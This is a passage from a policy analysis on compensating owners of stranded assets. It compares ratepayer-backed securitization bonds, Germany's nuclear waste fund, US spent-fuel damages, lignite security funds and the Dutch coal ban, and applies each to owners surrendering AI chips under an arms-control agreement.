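4. The separate company sells bonds to investors and pays the proceeds to the utility, which uses them to pay off lenders and shareholders.
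5. Customers pay the charge on each kilowatt-hour, even if they switch to another supplier. The utility collects the money for a trustee, who pays the bondholders.
6. At least once a year, the utility recalculates the charge. If customers have used less power or failed to pay their bills, the rate goes up for everyone. The commission checks only the arithmetic.

The adjustment can also lower the charge. For the year from October 2025, the Karn bonds required $115.9 million, but customers had overpaid by $3.8 million the year before. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) therefore approved a total of $112.1 million and cut the household rate from 0.46 to 0.40 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 658 kilowatt-hours a month now pays about $2.70 a month toward the Karn bonds.

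Investors accept a low interest rate because their repayment depends on the customers' payments, not on the utility's success. Almost nobody stops using electricity to avoid a charge of half a cent, and if some customers leave, the others make up the difference. Rating agencies usually give these bonds their top rating, triple-A.

Suppose customers still owe $500 million on a closed plant and repay it in equal yearly amounts over 15 years. At the utility's usual return of 9.5%, they would pay about $63.9 million a year. Bonds at 4.5% would reduce that to $46.6 million, saving customers $17.3 million a year, or about $260 million in total, before the cost of issuing the bonds.

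Most of the saving comes from no longer paying shareholders a return and the income tax on it, with only a small part from cheaper borrowing. Suppose shareholders provided half of the $500 million and earn 10% after tax. Customers also cover the company's income tax, so at a tax rate of 25% the shareholders' half costs customers about 13.3%. Lenders provided the other half at 5.7%, making the average 9.5%. Replacing both with bonds at 4.5% saves a little on the loans and much more on the shareholders' money. In an example from Saber Partners, 55% of the saving comes from no longer paying shareholders a return, 33% from lower income tax, and just 2% from lower interest.

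The utility gives up its future profit on the plant, which in this example would be $25 million in the first year and would shrink as customers paid off the balance. In exchange, its investors get their money back at once. They can put it into the utility's next power line or plant and earn a regulated return, so a utility with plenty to build may lose little.

### Karn, San Juan and Pleasant Prairie

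Consumers Energy agreed to close the Karn 1 and 2 coal units in 2023, eight years early. In September 2020 it asked to issue up to $702.8 million of bonds, and the commission approved $688.3 million. The utility's witnesses expected the bonds to pay 1.776% interest, compared with 7.40% for the utility's own capital, and to save customers about $126 million in present value. The saving would disappear if the interest rate on the bonds reached 6.829%.

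Interest rates rose sharply before the sale. According to Consumers Energy's *Form 8-K* (2023), the company sold $646 million of bonds in December 2023, and the payments listed by Consumers Energy (2024) imply a rate of about 5.3%. Linear interpolation between the company's two figures gives a saving of about $38 million at that rate. This estimate is rough because the utility's own cost of capital may also have changed, but most of the promised saving had probably disappeared.

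Michigan's attorney general wanted customers to repay the bonds over 14 years instead of eight. Her office's consultant calculated that this would increase the saving by $56.5 million, although customers would pay more interest in total. The result depends on the rate used to discount future payments. For the $500 million plant, 30-year bonds at 4.5% would cost customers $222 million more in total than 15-year bonds, but would appear to save $63 million more when discounted at the utility's 9.5%. When a bond's interest rate is below the discount rate, a longer term always increases the estimated saving, so that estimate is a poor guide to how long customers should keep paying.

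Hemlock Semiconductor, which described itself as the utility's largest customer, tried to avoid paying about $42 million in Karn charges. Its contract based its rate on the costs of a different plant. The state Court of Appeals ruled against it, noting that courts' power to review financing orders is "extremely limited" (FindLaw's *In re Application of Consumers Energy Company for a Financing Order*). The commission did exempt customers who were already buying from other suppliers on the day of the order.

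The San Juan coal plant in New Mexico shows what can go wrong when the utility chooses when to sell the bonds. Under the state's Energy Transition Act of 2019, regulators authorised up to $360.1 million of bonds in April 2020, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023). The plant stopped operating in 2022, but its main owner, Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), postponed the bonds and kept charging customers for the plant at the old rates. The New Mexico Department of Justice complained that customers would also have to pay for the rise in interest rates during the delay.

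Regulators had ordered PNM in June 2022 to lower its rates when the plant closed. Western Resource Advocates (2022), an environmental group, expected this to save customers $134 million by the end of 2023. PNM appealed, and the state's Supreme Court let it keep charging the old rates during the appeal (Western Resource Advocates' *PNM drops state Supreme Court appeal*). In a 2023 settlement, PNM agreed to credit customers $115 million and to compensate them if the bonds' interest rate exceeded 5.5%, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez Announces $115M Settlement with PNM*.

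PNM's *Prospectus* of November 2023 offered $175 million of bonds at 5.643% and $168.2 million at 6.028%, both above 5.5%, with the last payment due in 2048. The interest above 5.5% comes to about $1.1 million in the first full year, and PNM's (2025) list of charges and credits still included a credit for it.

In Wisconsin, We Energies closed the Pleasant Prairie plant in 2018 because it was expensive to run. The company agreed with consumer and industry groups to refinance only $100 million that it had spent on pollution controls. According to the Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin, one of those groups, the company estimated that this would save customers $40 million over time. WUWM (2019) reported that the utility could keep earning a profit on part of its other spending on the closed plant.

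### Longer bonds and a dispute over their price

In the newest case, in Canada, the Nova Scotia Energy Board (2026) approved C$1 billion of bonds over 30 years on 4 December 2026. About C$741 million of this is for coal and other thermal plants that customers have not finished paying for. Nova Scotia Power estimates that customers will save C$265.6 million, because its shareholders will no longer earn a return on these costs. The new charge could still add 2.9% to household bills in 2027, or 6.8% together with an increase approved earlier (Stevens, 2026, *Power bills in Nova Scotia may spike as utility looks to refinance*).

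The Nova Scotia Energy Board's *Notice of Paper Hearing* (2026) lists another C$214.5 million for fuel and purchased power. Customers in the 2050s will therefore pay for electricity that other people used in the 2020s. In October 2026, the think tank IEEFA criticised a Virginia plan to spread gas costs over just seven years, arguing that the plan hid the true price of fossil-fuel power (*Time to put the brakes on Dominion’s fuel cost securitizations*).

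Combining costs like this also makes it hard to tell how much securitization saves on the plant itself. According to Utility Dive, one Missouri utility got permission to issue bonds for $81.2 million of costs from its Asbury coal plant and $199.6 million from a winter storm, with an estimated saving of $65.6 million for both together.

Customers may also be paying investors more than they need to. Saber Partners compares bonds that the Louisiana utility Cleco sold in March 2025 with triple-A corporate bonds of similar length. Cleco's longer bonds paid 0.95 percentage points more than US government debt, while the corporate bonds paid about 0.33 points more. On $205 million, the gap costs customers about $1.3 million in the first year. Saber Partners blames a decision to classify these bonds as asset-backed securities, which fewer investors buy, instead of as corporate bonds. In September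 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission was taking comments on changing this classification. Critics say it costs customers billions, but the utilities' trade association asked to keep it (Sturgis, 2026, *Utility group EEI backs recovery bond reclassification that drives up electric bills*).

### Customers, shareholders and later regulators

PNM's customers will pay until 2048 for a plant that closed in 2022. Whether such bonds save customers money depends on what the regulator would otherwise have allowed. Supporters say customers would have had to pay for the plant anyway, and at a higher rate. But if the regulator let the utility recover the $500 million over 15 years with no return, customers would pay $33.3 million a year, less than the $46.6 million a year they would pay for the bonds. Consumers Energy compared its bonds with a full return on Karn until 2031, as if the units were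 still running. The bonds save customers money compared with that alternative, but a stricter regulator might have saved them more.

Shareholders get their whole investment back, even if the plant was a bad investment. The best argument for this is that it gets plants closed. A utility that earns a return on an uneconomic plant has a reason to keep it open, and the bonds remove that reason. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* that federal emergency orders can still keep a plant running. The utility also usually decides whether to use the bonds, and Consumers Energy never issued the ones Michigan approved in 2017. A Colorado bill that passed its first committee in April 2026 would let regulators order a utility to issue them, according to The Gazette's *Colorado regulators could force Xcel customers to pay for troubled plant*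 (2026).

Bonds can also raise money for workers who lose their jobs and communities that lose tax revenue. Feibelman's *Energy Transition Act Explained* describes how New Mexico's act provides funds for workers, the county and site cleanup. A bill before the Colorado General Assembly would have set aside part of the bond proceeds for affected workers and communities. This money helps the towns, but it does not address the complaint about shareholders, because customers repay it too.

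The third objection is that the bonds bind later regulators. A future commission cannot reduce the charge, even if it concludes that the utility wasted money on the plant. In return, customers pay a lower interest rate, because investors would demand more if the charge could be cut. Officials can still recover money from the utility in other ways. Under the San Juan settlement, PNM pays its credits through a separate item on the bill, which leaves the bond charge unchanged.

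Nobody can correct the order later, so the first review has to be thorough. In Michigan, the attorney general's consultant complained that Consumers Energy had called the model behind its payment schedule proprietary and refused to show him the calculations. Saber Partners quotes a contract that let a commission's own adviser rely on the information it received without checking it. Saber Partners sells advice on these bonds and would gain from stricter reviews, but the contract supports its point.

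### Who would repay bonds for chips?

Securitization saves electricity customers money because it replaces a return they are already paying. Nobody pays a regulated return on AI chips, so bonds to compensate chip owners would create a new bill. They could still let a government compensate owners immediately and spread the cost over many years, if somebody reliable repaid the bonds.

The laboratory with 64 H100s had a stranded cost of $700,000, or about $10,900 per chip. At the same cost per chip, 5 million H100-equivalents would have a stranded cost of about $55 billion. Repaying that at 4.5% interest would take $5.1 billion a year over 15 years. Over five years, which is closer to the chips' useful life, it would take $12.5 billion a year.

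A banker who testified for Consumers Energy named four conditions for a triple-A rating. The order must be irrevocable, customers must be unable to avoid the charge, the rate must adjust automatically, and the total must not put too much strain on those who pay. A legislature could meet the first and third conditions for chips with a similar law, but meeting the other two would depend on whom it charged.

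Inspectors could help collect a levy on permitted AI services at the declared facilities. If all 5 million H100-equivalents ran constantly, the levy would have to be about 12 cents per H100-hour over 15 years, or 28 cents over five. The laboratory's remaining legal uses earn only about 30 cents an hour after running costs. If owners had to absorb the levy, they would be paying for their own compensation. If they passed it on and lost users, the automatic adjustment would raise the rate for the remaining users and drive more of them away, whereas electricity customers have far fewer ways to avoid the charge.

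The promise to investors could also make it more expensive to tighten the rules on AI, which an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI should avoid. Michigan has pledged not to take or permit any action that would reduce the value of the charge. A government that made the same pledge about a charge on AI services might have to compensate bondholders before it could restrict those services further.

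**Cloud computing.** A levy on all cloud services, including storage and ordinary business software, would have a broader and steadier base. If customers spent $500 billion a year on them, a levy of about 1% would raise the $5.1 billion. The revenue would also depend much less on the rules for AI. The government could charge customers based on their location so that they couldn't avoid the levy by switching to foreign suppliers, much as Michigan's charge applies whichever company generates the power. Large companies could still avoid it by running their own servers. The revenue might be secure enough to support bonds, though probably at a higher interest rate than an electricity charge. The levy would be harder to justify to a hospital that only stores its records in the cloud, because the hospital would be helping to compensate AI companies.

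**General taxation** is the most secure source of repayment in a country with good credit, and it makes the separate company unnecessary. Even triple-A utility bonds pay more interest than US government debt, so the federal government could borrow the $55 billion more cheaply. American states have a reason to prefer customer-backed bonds, because these do not count as state debt, as Wisconsin's law specifies. A national government might also like to keep the cost out of its budget, but taxpayers would then pay extra interest. There is a case for charging taxpayers directly, since the whole population would benefit if the agreement prevented a catastrophe.

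The government could issue ordinary bonds and still put a modest levy on AI services to recover part of the cost. If the levy raised less than expected, or new restrictions reduced its revenue, taxpayers would cover the shortfall and bondholders would have no claim against the restrictions.

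## Passing end-of-life liabilities to the state

The bonds in Michigan and New Mexico repay money that utilities had already spent. Owners of closed plants can also face future costs for dismantling the plant, storing its waste or restoring its land. A government can compensate an owner by taking over these end-of-life liabilities and charging less than their expected cost. Suppose an owner expects to spend €400 million on cleaning up a site, and the state agrees to do the work for €250 million. The owner gains €150 million, as it would from a cash payment, and no longer bears the risk that the cleanup will cost more than expected.

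In 2017, Germany's nuclear companies paid about €24.1 billion into a public fund, and in exchange the state took over the storage of their waste. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay the companies a tenth of that amount in a separate settlement for lost generation and frustrated investments. If the state charged 10% too little for taking the waste, the companies gained about as much from the undercharge as from the whole 2021 settlement.

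### What the €24.1 billion bought

Until then, each company was responsible for its own reactors and waste. The companies recorded the expected costs as provisions in their accounts, but they had invested the money in their businesses, including power plants that were losing value. If one of them failed, taxpayers would have to pay for its waste.

In October 2015 the government appointed a commission, the KFK, to find a safer arrangement. It reported in April 2016, and parliament enacted its main proposals that December. According to BGZ (2026), the federal company that runs the interim stores, the operators decommission and dismantle their reactors and package the waste properly, while the federal government carries out and finances interim storage and final disposal. The fund, called KENFO, reimburses the government for the cost of storage but pays nothing toward dismantling.

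The payment had three parts. The base sum, meant to cover the expected cost of storage, was about €17.4 billion on 1 January 2017. A risk premium of about 35% added €6.2 billion, and half a year's interest at 4.58% added about €0.5 billion by the payment date in July.

A company that paid only the base sum would have remained liable if the fund ran short, but paying the premium as well removed that liability. All the companies paid it, and Awawda and Wimmers (2024) point out in *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund KENFO’s Long-Term Funding* that the state now has no mechanism for asking them for more. The companies still bear the risk that dismantling will cost more than they expect, while taxpayers bear that risk for storage.

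The utilities objected to the price. On the day the commission reported, EnBW said in a press release, *Energy companies are ready for a joint solution*, that the "huge risk premium" would overburden the companies.

As part of the deal, the companies dropped a number of lawsuits, including claims over the three-month shutdown in 2011 and disputes about who should pay for the repository search. They kept the most valuable cases, which were Vattenfall's arbitration and the companies' challenge to a tax on nuclear fuel. The Constitutional Court struck down that tax in June 2017, weeks before the payment was due, and the government had to refund more than €6 billion, about as much as the premium. The refund made the payment much easier to afford, though it was not a discount on the waste deal, since the tax had been unlawful anyway.

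### Will the money last?

The fund has to pay for storage until the end of the century. Net Zero Investor's *Germany's nuclear legacy* reports that the fund manages €24 billion, spent €805 million in 2024 and targets a return of 3.7% a year after inflation, and that the total cost could reach €130 billion. At the target return, the fund would earn about €890 million a year, which would cover spending at the 2024 level but leave little for building a repository.

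A critical study by the economist Heinz-J. Bontrup, summarised in idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), finds that the fund paid out about €5.2 billion between 2017 and 2025 but earned only €2.37 billion from its investments. He calculates an average return of 1% and expects the money to run out before 2099. His figure probably understates the fund's performance. The fund received €24.1 billion, so without any gains it would have €18.9 billion left after these payouts. If it holds about €24 billion today, its investments have gained roughly €5 billion, including gains on assets it has not sold. That would still be only about 2.5% a year before inflation.

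The fund's result for 2025 was 65.6% higher than the year before, according to *Kenfo fährt Rekordergebnis ein* (Geschwill, 2026), but one good year is weak evidence of how the fund will perform over the next seventy years.

The nuclear waste repository is a bigger problem. Germany planned to choose a site by 2031 and seal the repository around 2080. *Assessing the Long-Term Funding Adequacy and Generational Equity of State Funds* (Wimmers, Awawda and von Hirschhausen, 2025) reports that official bodies and their advisers now expect a site to be chosen between 2046 and 2074. The later date comes from an Öko-Institut report for the federal waste regulator. According to heise online's *Nuclear waste repository*, that report found that tests at possible sites would take longer than planned.

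Delay can help or hurt such a fund, depending on whether its investments or the costs grow faster. Suppose a repository would cost €10 billion at today's prices and the fund earns 3.7% a year. The table shows how much the fund would need today.

| Yearly rise in costs | If the bill comes in 30 years | If the bill comes in 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €6.1 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 4% | €10.9 billion | €12.2 billion |

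Each year of delay also adds a year of guarding and maintaining the interim stores, so even the first row is less reassuring than it looks.

*The Financial Risks of Delays in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2026) simulates many such combinations. Even on optimistic assumptions, the German fund would need to earn between 5.91% and 6.63% a year, or receive up to €31.07 billion in extra money as of 2024. A fund can earn such returns for a while. The part of Britain's decommissioning fund that can invest in a mix of assets grew by 6.9% a year over a decade, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). But that part was only about a fifth of the British fund, and the German fund would have to do nearly as well until 2100.

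A weakness shared by these estimates is that Wimmers and colleagues took their costs from a 2015 study that relied on the utilities' own provisions, and nobody has made an independent estimate since.

### A fair price or a hidden subsidy?

Before the transfer became law, the environmental groups Umweltinstitut München and .ausgestrahlt objected to it in their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändeanhörung*, on the principle that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. Bontrup made a similar complaint to the Bundestag in 2016. The European Commission reviewed the deal as state aid but approved the transfer because it considered the support proportionate, according to Clean Energy Wire's *State aid* (2017).

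The estimated shortfall roughly indicates how large the subsidy could be. The highest estimate, €31 billion in 2024, is equivalent to about €24 billion in 2017 at a return of 3.7%. If that estimate is right, the companies should have paid twice as much as they did.

That overstates what the state gave up, because it might never have collected the money. Some of the bills will come due 60 or 80 years from now, and few companies can be relied on to last that long. If the state had an even chance of recovering a €24 billion shortfall from the companies, it gave up about €12 billion. In return, it received cash while the utilities' finances were getting worse.

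The companies could also say that they do not control the search for a repository. If the state takes 40 years longer than planned, it seems reasonable for the state to bear the extra cost. But the delay explains only part of the gap, since Wimmers and colleagues find that the fund would probably fall short even if the search had kept to schedule. The deal therefore probably contained a subsidy, though the state had good reason to want the money while the companies still had it. The commission's worst mistake was to leave out a way to share later gains and losses. For example, the companies could have paid a smaller premium and remained liable for half of any overrun until 2050.

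### When the state fails to collect the waste

The United States also promised to take nuclear waste from its owners, but it has not done so. Under a 1982 law, utilities signed contracts with the Department of Energy and paid a fee on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear power. In exchange, the department agreed to start collecting their spent fuel by January 1998. It still has no repository, so the owners store the fuel themselves and sue the government for the cost.

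By 2024, the US government had paid nuclear utilities about $11.1 billion in damages for failing to collect their spent fuel, and its auditors expected it to pay another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024). In testimony to Congress, Cawley (2009) had put the total at just over $12 billion, assuming that collection began by 2020. The damages come from general taxation, while the fees that utilities paid for disposal remain in a fund that held about $51.4 billion at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department of Energy. Failing to collect the fuel may therefore cost taxpayers about as much as the government has saved to dispose of it.

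Each payment covers only past costs, so plant owners have to keep suing. *NorthStar Vermont Yankee, LLC v. The United States* (2024) was the third round of litigation over a single plant, with a claim of $191 million for 2014 to 2018. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts shut down in 1992, and Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 17 No. 45* reports that its owner was due another payment for 2017 to 2021 and could sue again for later years. The parties also dispute whether owners are being paid twice, and in June 2025 the government asked an appeals court to reduce some owners' awards by the amount they had already recovered from the earnings of their plants' trust funds (Lotshaw (2025), in *Feds Want Nuke Trust Earnings To Offset DOE Breach Awards*).

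The German deal is much better for owners, because their responsibility ended when they paid. The American contracts are better for the public in one way, because the cost of delay shows up as a bill every year. In Germany that cost stays hidden in forecasts for a fund that will not run out for decades.

### Security funds for lignite mines

Germany left the cost of restoring its lignite mines with the operators. They have to stabilise the slopes, fill or flood the pits and manage the groundwater, which can take decades after mining ends. In Lusatia, the states of Brandenburg and Saxony feared that the mine operator, LEAG, might not have the money by then. They signed agreements in 2018 and 2019 under which LEAG builds up savings in separate companies pledged to the states. If LEAG becomes insolvent, the states can use this money for the mines before other creditors get it.

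With a security fund, the owner still pays if restoration costs more than expected, so the fund contains no hidden subsidy as long as the owner stays solvent. But it fills slowly. LEAG was to pay in from its mining income over many years, and early closure or low electricity prices could end that income before the fund was full. The 2021 contract therefore directed LEAG's closure compensation into these companies, so that the money would also secure the restoration of the mines.

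Some mining costs never end. In Germany's former hard-coal regions, pumps have to run permanently to control the mine water. The RAG-Stiftung, a foundation set up to pay for the pumping, aims to do so from investment income alone, although the yearly cost has risen with inflation since 2019. If that income covers the cost, the foundation can keep its capital intact and doesn't need an estimate of when the pumping will end.

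### What happens to chips after surrender

An owner who gives up AI chips has four possible costs left:

- **Data erasure.** The chips' own memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the drives in the same servers may hold customers' data or a trained model.
- **Secure storage**, if the chips have to wait for a place in a monitored facility or for destruction.
- **Certified destruction**, with an inspector present.
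- **Electronic waste.** An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the laboratory with 64 H100s would have about a tonne.

None of these costs is large compared with the price of the chips. Suppose erasure, destruction and recycling cost $500 per chip, or $4,000 per server, which is probably an overestimate. The laboratory would pay $32,000, about 2.5% of the $1.3 million in income it lost through the agreement. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the bill would be $50 million, against a purchase price of around $3.1 billion. Storage could add up over time, at $19,200 a year for the laboratory if each server costs $200 a month to store. Nuclear waste is expensive because nobody can end its storage costs by destroying it, but the government could destroy the chips at any time.

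Disposal costs are therefore too small to bargain with. A government should offer free collection and destruction, mainly because it would spare small owners some trouble and give them one less reason to keep old hardware. It should copy the drives that inspectors need before anyone erases them, since the data may show what a cluster was used for.

Taking over an owner's building and electricity contracts would be a substantial form of compensation. An owner who has to switch off a cluster may still owe years of rent and payments for power it no longer needs. If these came to $150 million a year for a cluster of 100,000 H100s and had ten years left, the owner would owe $1.5 billion, almost half of what the chips cost. The government might recover some of the money by renting the building to someone with a permitted use.

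Owners would probably also value a release from liability. Under strict rules, a company might face severe penalties if registered chips went missing, even after it had handed them over. A receipt ending that liability on delivery to the secure site would cost the government little. Unlike the German utilities, owners shouldn't have to pay a premium for this release, because the remaining risk is small and under the government's control.

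The American experience suggests that the contract should also set a fixed daily fee, which the government would owe for each server it fails to collect on the agreed date because the secure sites are full. Owners would then not have to sue for their storage costs every few years, and officials would have a reason to build enough space in time.

A security deposit, like the lignite funds, could help ensure that owners destroy their old chips, but it would have to be much larger than the cost of destruction. The laboratory saves only $500 by not shredding an H100, while it might get $6,000 by selling the chip to someone building a hidden cluster. The deposit would have to exceed that price, and the government would have to raise it if smugglers offered more. For chips already in use, the government could withhold the same amount from the owner's compensation until an inspector certified the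 destruction.

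## Notice periods in place of cash

Instead of paying owners, a government can announce a closure in advance and let them keep earning until it takes effect. If this notice period is long enough, owners recover much of their investment from customers, and the state may owe nothing. The Netherlands took this approach when it banned coal power, and Dutch courts have refused to order compensation. The courts relied more on warnings that ministers gave before the newest plants were built than on the length of the notice.

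### The Dutch ban on coal power

The Dutch law took effect on 20 December 2019. It requires power plants to stop burning coal but does not order them to close. The deadline depends on a plant's efficiency and on whether it can also use biomass or supply renewable heat, according to the European Commission's *Staatssteun SA.54537 (2020/NN)* (2020).

| Plant | Owner | Coal banned from | Time since parliament passed the law | Payment for the ban |
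|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg 8 | Vattenfall | January 2020 | Three weeks | €52.5 million |
| Amer 9 | RWE | January 2025 | Five years | None |
| Eemshaven | RWE | January 2030 | Ten years | None |
| MPP3 | Uniper | January 2030 | Ten years | None |
| Rotterdam | Onyx | January 2030 | Ten years | None |

RWE and Uniper, both German companies, objected to the lack of payment, not to the decision to end coal power. RWE wanted €1.4 billion, while Uniper did not disclose a figure, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Both said that the Dutch government had invited them to build. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Netherlands Coal Phase-Out and the Resulting RWE and Uniper ICSID Arbitrations* (2021), Uniper argued that it had invested before the 2015 Paris climate agreement and could not have foreseen a ban, and RWE argued that its plants could not make a profit on any other fuel. The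 government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments.

On 30 November 2022 the District Court in The Hague rejected all the claims. The companies had relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter (Levashova, *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*, 2023). The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but classed the interference as regulation, not as expropriation in practice. Uniper would keep the use of its site and had already announced plans for it without coal. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) goes through the reasoning.

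The court also held that owners could have foreseen a ban if their plants did not cut emissions very significantly before 2020. It took into account that the owners could still earn revenue and limit their losses during the transition, according to *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*, an article by SOMO, a research group that monitors multinational companies.

### How much the ten years counted

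Both companies appealed. In June 2025 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled against Uniper and explained how much weight it gave to the notice period (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025).

Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on MPP3, which began generating in 2014. It argued that the plant would have to close in 2030 and would then be worthless, so the ban amounted to expropriation. Under Dutch case law, a ban amounts to expropriation only if the owner keeps no economic interest in the assets of the business and no meaningful use for them. Uniper had a lease of more than 79 years on well-placed port land and was planning to make hydrogen nearby. In its 2022 sustainability report, it said that "coal-fired power generation has no future at Uniper", but that the sites did have a future.

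The judges nevertheless assumed the worst case for Uniper, in which the plant closes and the interference is very serious. They also rejected as unproven the government's argument that coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway.

What Uniper knew when it made its final investment decision in April 2009 counted heavily against it. A 2005 government report had warned that a coal plant built then would last until about 2050, by which time it could no longer emit carbon dioxide. In June 2007 the environment minister told parliament that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with the country's climate goals. New plants had to be ready for carbon capture equipment, and she wanted to make its use compulsory within ten years. Uniper's predecessor wrote in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture to be feasible by 2020, but MPP3 never captured any carbon dioxide. The court held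 that a careful investor should have expected the state to cut the emissions in some other way, even though no minister had mentioned a ban.

The court gave the ten-year transition only "some weight". The transition helped the government's case because 2030 was the latest date its climate obligations allowed, and Uniper could use the plant without restriction until then. A minister had told parliament that the transition periods were compensation in kind, but the court treated them as a supporting argument because Uniper still faced a ban about 15 years after opening the plant.

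Uniper had a better case than this result suggests. In 2003 a minister wrote that anyone considering a coal plant needed to be sure it could still run in fifteen years. In 2004 the government said that emissions trading removed its climate objection to new coal plants. But Uniper made its final decision almost two years after the much clearer warning of June 2007, and the plant will have burned coal for about 16 years. The judgment leaves open whether ten years' notice would be enough for an owner who had received no warning.

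RWE lost a parallel appeal over Amer 9, for which it had at first claimed €62 million. The plant dated from 1993 and ran entirely on biomass by the time the ban applied to it, so RWE lost only the option of going back to coal. Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) judged this interference to be moderate at most, even if the plant had to close once its biomass subsidy ended in 2027.

### What the Netherlands did pay for

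Hemweg was the exception because it had no transition period. The 650 MW plant in Amsterdam had opened in 1994 and could not be converted to burn biomass. The law allows payment to an owner that suffers disproportionately compared with other coal operators, and the government accepted that Hemweg's owner, Vattenfall, did.

Vattenfall's compensation of €52.5 million, about €81,000 per MW, was meant to equal the profit Hemweg would have made over a few more years, before it needed major investment. Vattenfall forecast the plant's output and electricity prices, subtracted costs and tax, and discounted the result at 9.1% a year. It then adjusted for redundancy costs and for the tax it would save by writing the plant off early. Independent experts checked the assumptions. The European Commission thought a Dutch court would very probably have awarded compensation, though not necessarily this amount.

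A temporary limit on the newer plants was much more expensive. From January 2022 the government restricted their coal use to about 35% of capacity, to meet a court order on emissions. The climate minister explained in a letter to parliament that the European Convention required compensation (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023)). He lifted the limit in June 2022 because the war in Ukraine had made gas scarce. RWE still received an award of €331.8 million and Uniper €165.3 million, including interest, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2024). Onyx got nothing, because its lost income resulted from its own decision to extend maintenance. The European Commission found in April 2026 that the payments were not state aid (MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026)).

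The Netherlands therefore owed €497 million for about half a year of partial restriction, but has owed RWE and Uniper nothing for a permanent ban. The difference is easier to understand because the restriction cut into the years that the government had described as compensation in kind. The amount was high partly because the formula used energy prices from a single day, 21 December 2021, when they were extremely high. A government decree had fixed the method before the restriction took effect, and the minister said he could not change it afterwards. A formula for chips should use average prices over several months.

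### The treaty cases

RWE and Uniper also took the Netherlands to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, as Vattenfall had done to Germany. Neither case reached a ruling on compensation. Uniper ran into financial trouble in 2022, the German government took it over, and Uniper then withdrew its claim at that government's request, according to SOMO's *RWE's arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023). By then the two cases had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million.

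The Netherlands had meanwhile asked German courts to declare RWE's arbitration invalid under EU law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so on 27 July 2023, as the minister reported in another letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023). The ruling did not bind the arbitrators, who decide on their own jurisdiction, but RWE asked to end the case in October. The tribunal closed it in January 2024, according to Sovereign Arbitration Advisors' *Discontinuation of climate-related ICSID Cases against The Netherlands*. RWE got no settlement, unlike Vattenfall, which had pursued its claim until Germany settled.

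### German closures by order

Germany now also closes hard-coal plants without payment. When its last auction attracted too few bids, the Bundesnetzagentur made up the shortfall by banning coal at the oldest plant on its list, EnBW's HLB7, a unit of nearly 780 MW. The ban takes effect 30 months after the order. By August 2023 the agency had used such orders for three plants totalling 1.4 GW, and from 2027 these orders will be its only way of closing hard-coal plants.

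EnBW and the auction's winners both had about 30 months to adjust, but EnBW received no money, so notice did not really replace cash here. A winning bid for HLB7 at the price cap would have been worth about €69 million.

The better argument for not paying is the plants' age. If owners write a plant off evenly over 40 years, a 38-year-old plant has 5% of its cost left, and 30 months' notice is enough to recover it. Closing the oldest plants first therefore keeps compensation claims small. The same order would work badly for AI chips, because it would leave the newest chips, which can train the most capable models, until last.

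### How much a notice period is worth

The value of notice depends on how long the asset lasts. If an owner recovers the cost in equal yearly amounts, the calculation is:

Share of cost unrecovered = 1 − (notice period ÷ useful life)

Two years' notice leaves 95% of the cost of a new 40-year power plant unrecovered, compared with 60% for a new five-year chip. The 120 days in Article V of the MIRI draft would leave about 99% of the plant's cost and 93% of the chip's cost unrecovered.

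Most assets earn more when they are new, and owners value early income more than late income. Suppose *k* is the yearly rate at which earnings decline plus the owner's discount rate, *t* is the notice period and *T* is the useful life, both in years. The part of the asset's value that lies beyond the closing date is then:

Share of value lost = (e^(−kt) − e^(−kT)) ÷ (1 − e^(−kT))

The numerator is the earnings the owner loses after the notice ends, and the denominator is all earnings over the asset's life. The table uses illustrative rates of 8% for the plant and 40% for the chip.

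| Notice | Plant, equal amounts | Plant, declining earnings | Chip, equal amounts | Chip, declining earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| 2 years | 95% | 85% | 60% | 36% |
| 10 years | 75% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

Even a long notice period can leave the owner of a power plant with a large loss. If Uniper had written MPP3 off evenly over 40 years from 2014, it would still have about €960 million to recover in 2030. Two years' notice would help a chip owner much more than a plant owner, but 120 days would help either very little.

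Notice periods can be shorter for chips already in use. The laboratory with 64 H100s had expected to earn $900,000, $600,000 and $300,000 in the chips' last three years, and the legal uses would bring in $500,000 of that total. If income from the legal uses declines in the same proportion, one year's notice halves the laboratory's loss from $1.3 million to $650,000. Two years' notice reduces it to about $217,000.

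### How fast chips lose value

Nobody knows what rate of decline to use for chips, but company accounts give one indication. From January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its own from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave use six years. A longer assumed life raises reported profits, so companies have a reason to be optimistic.

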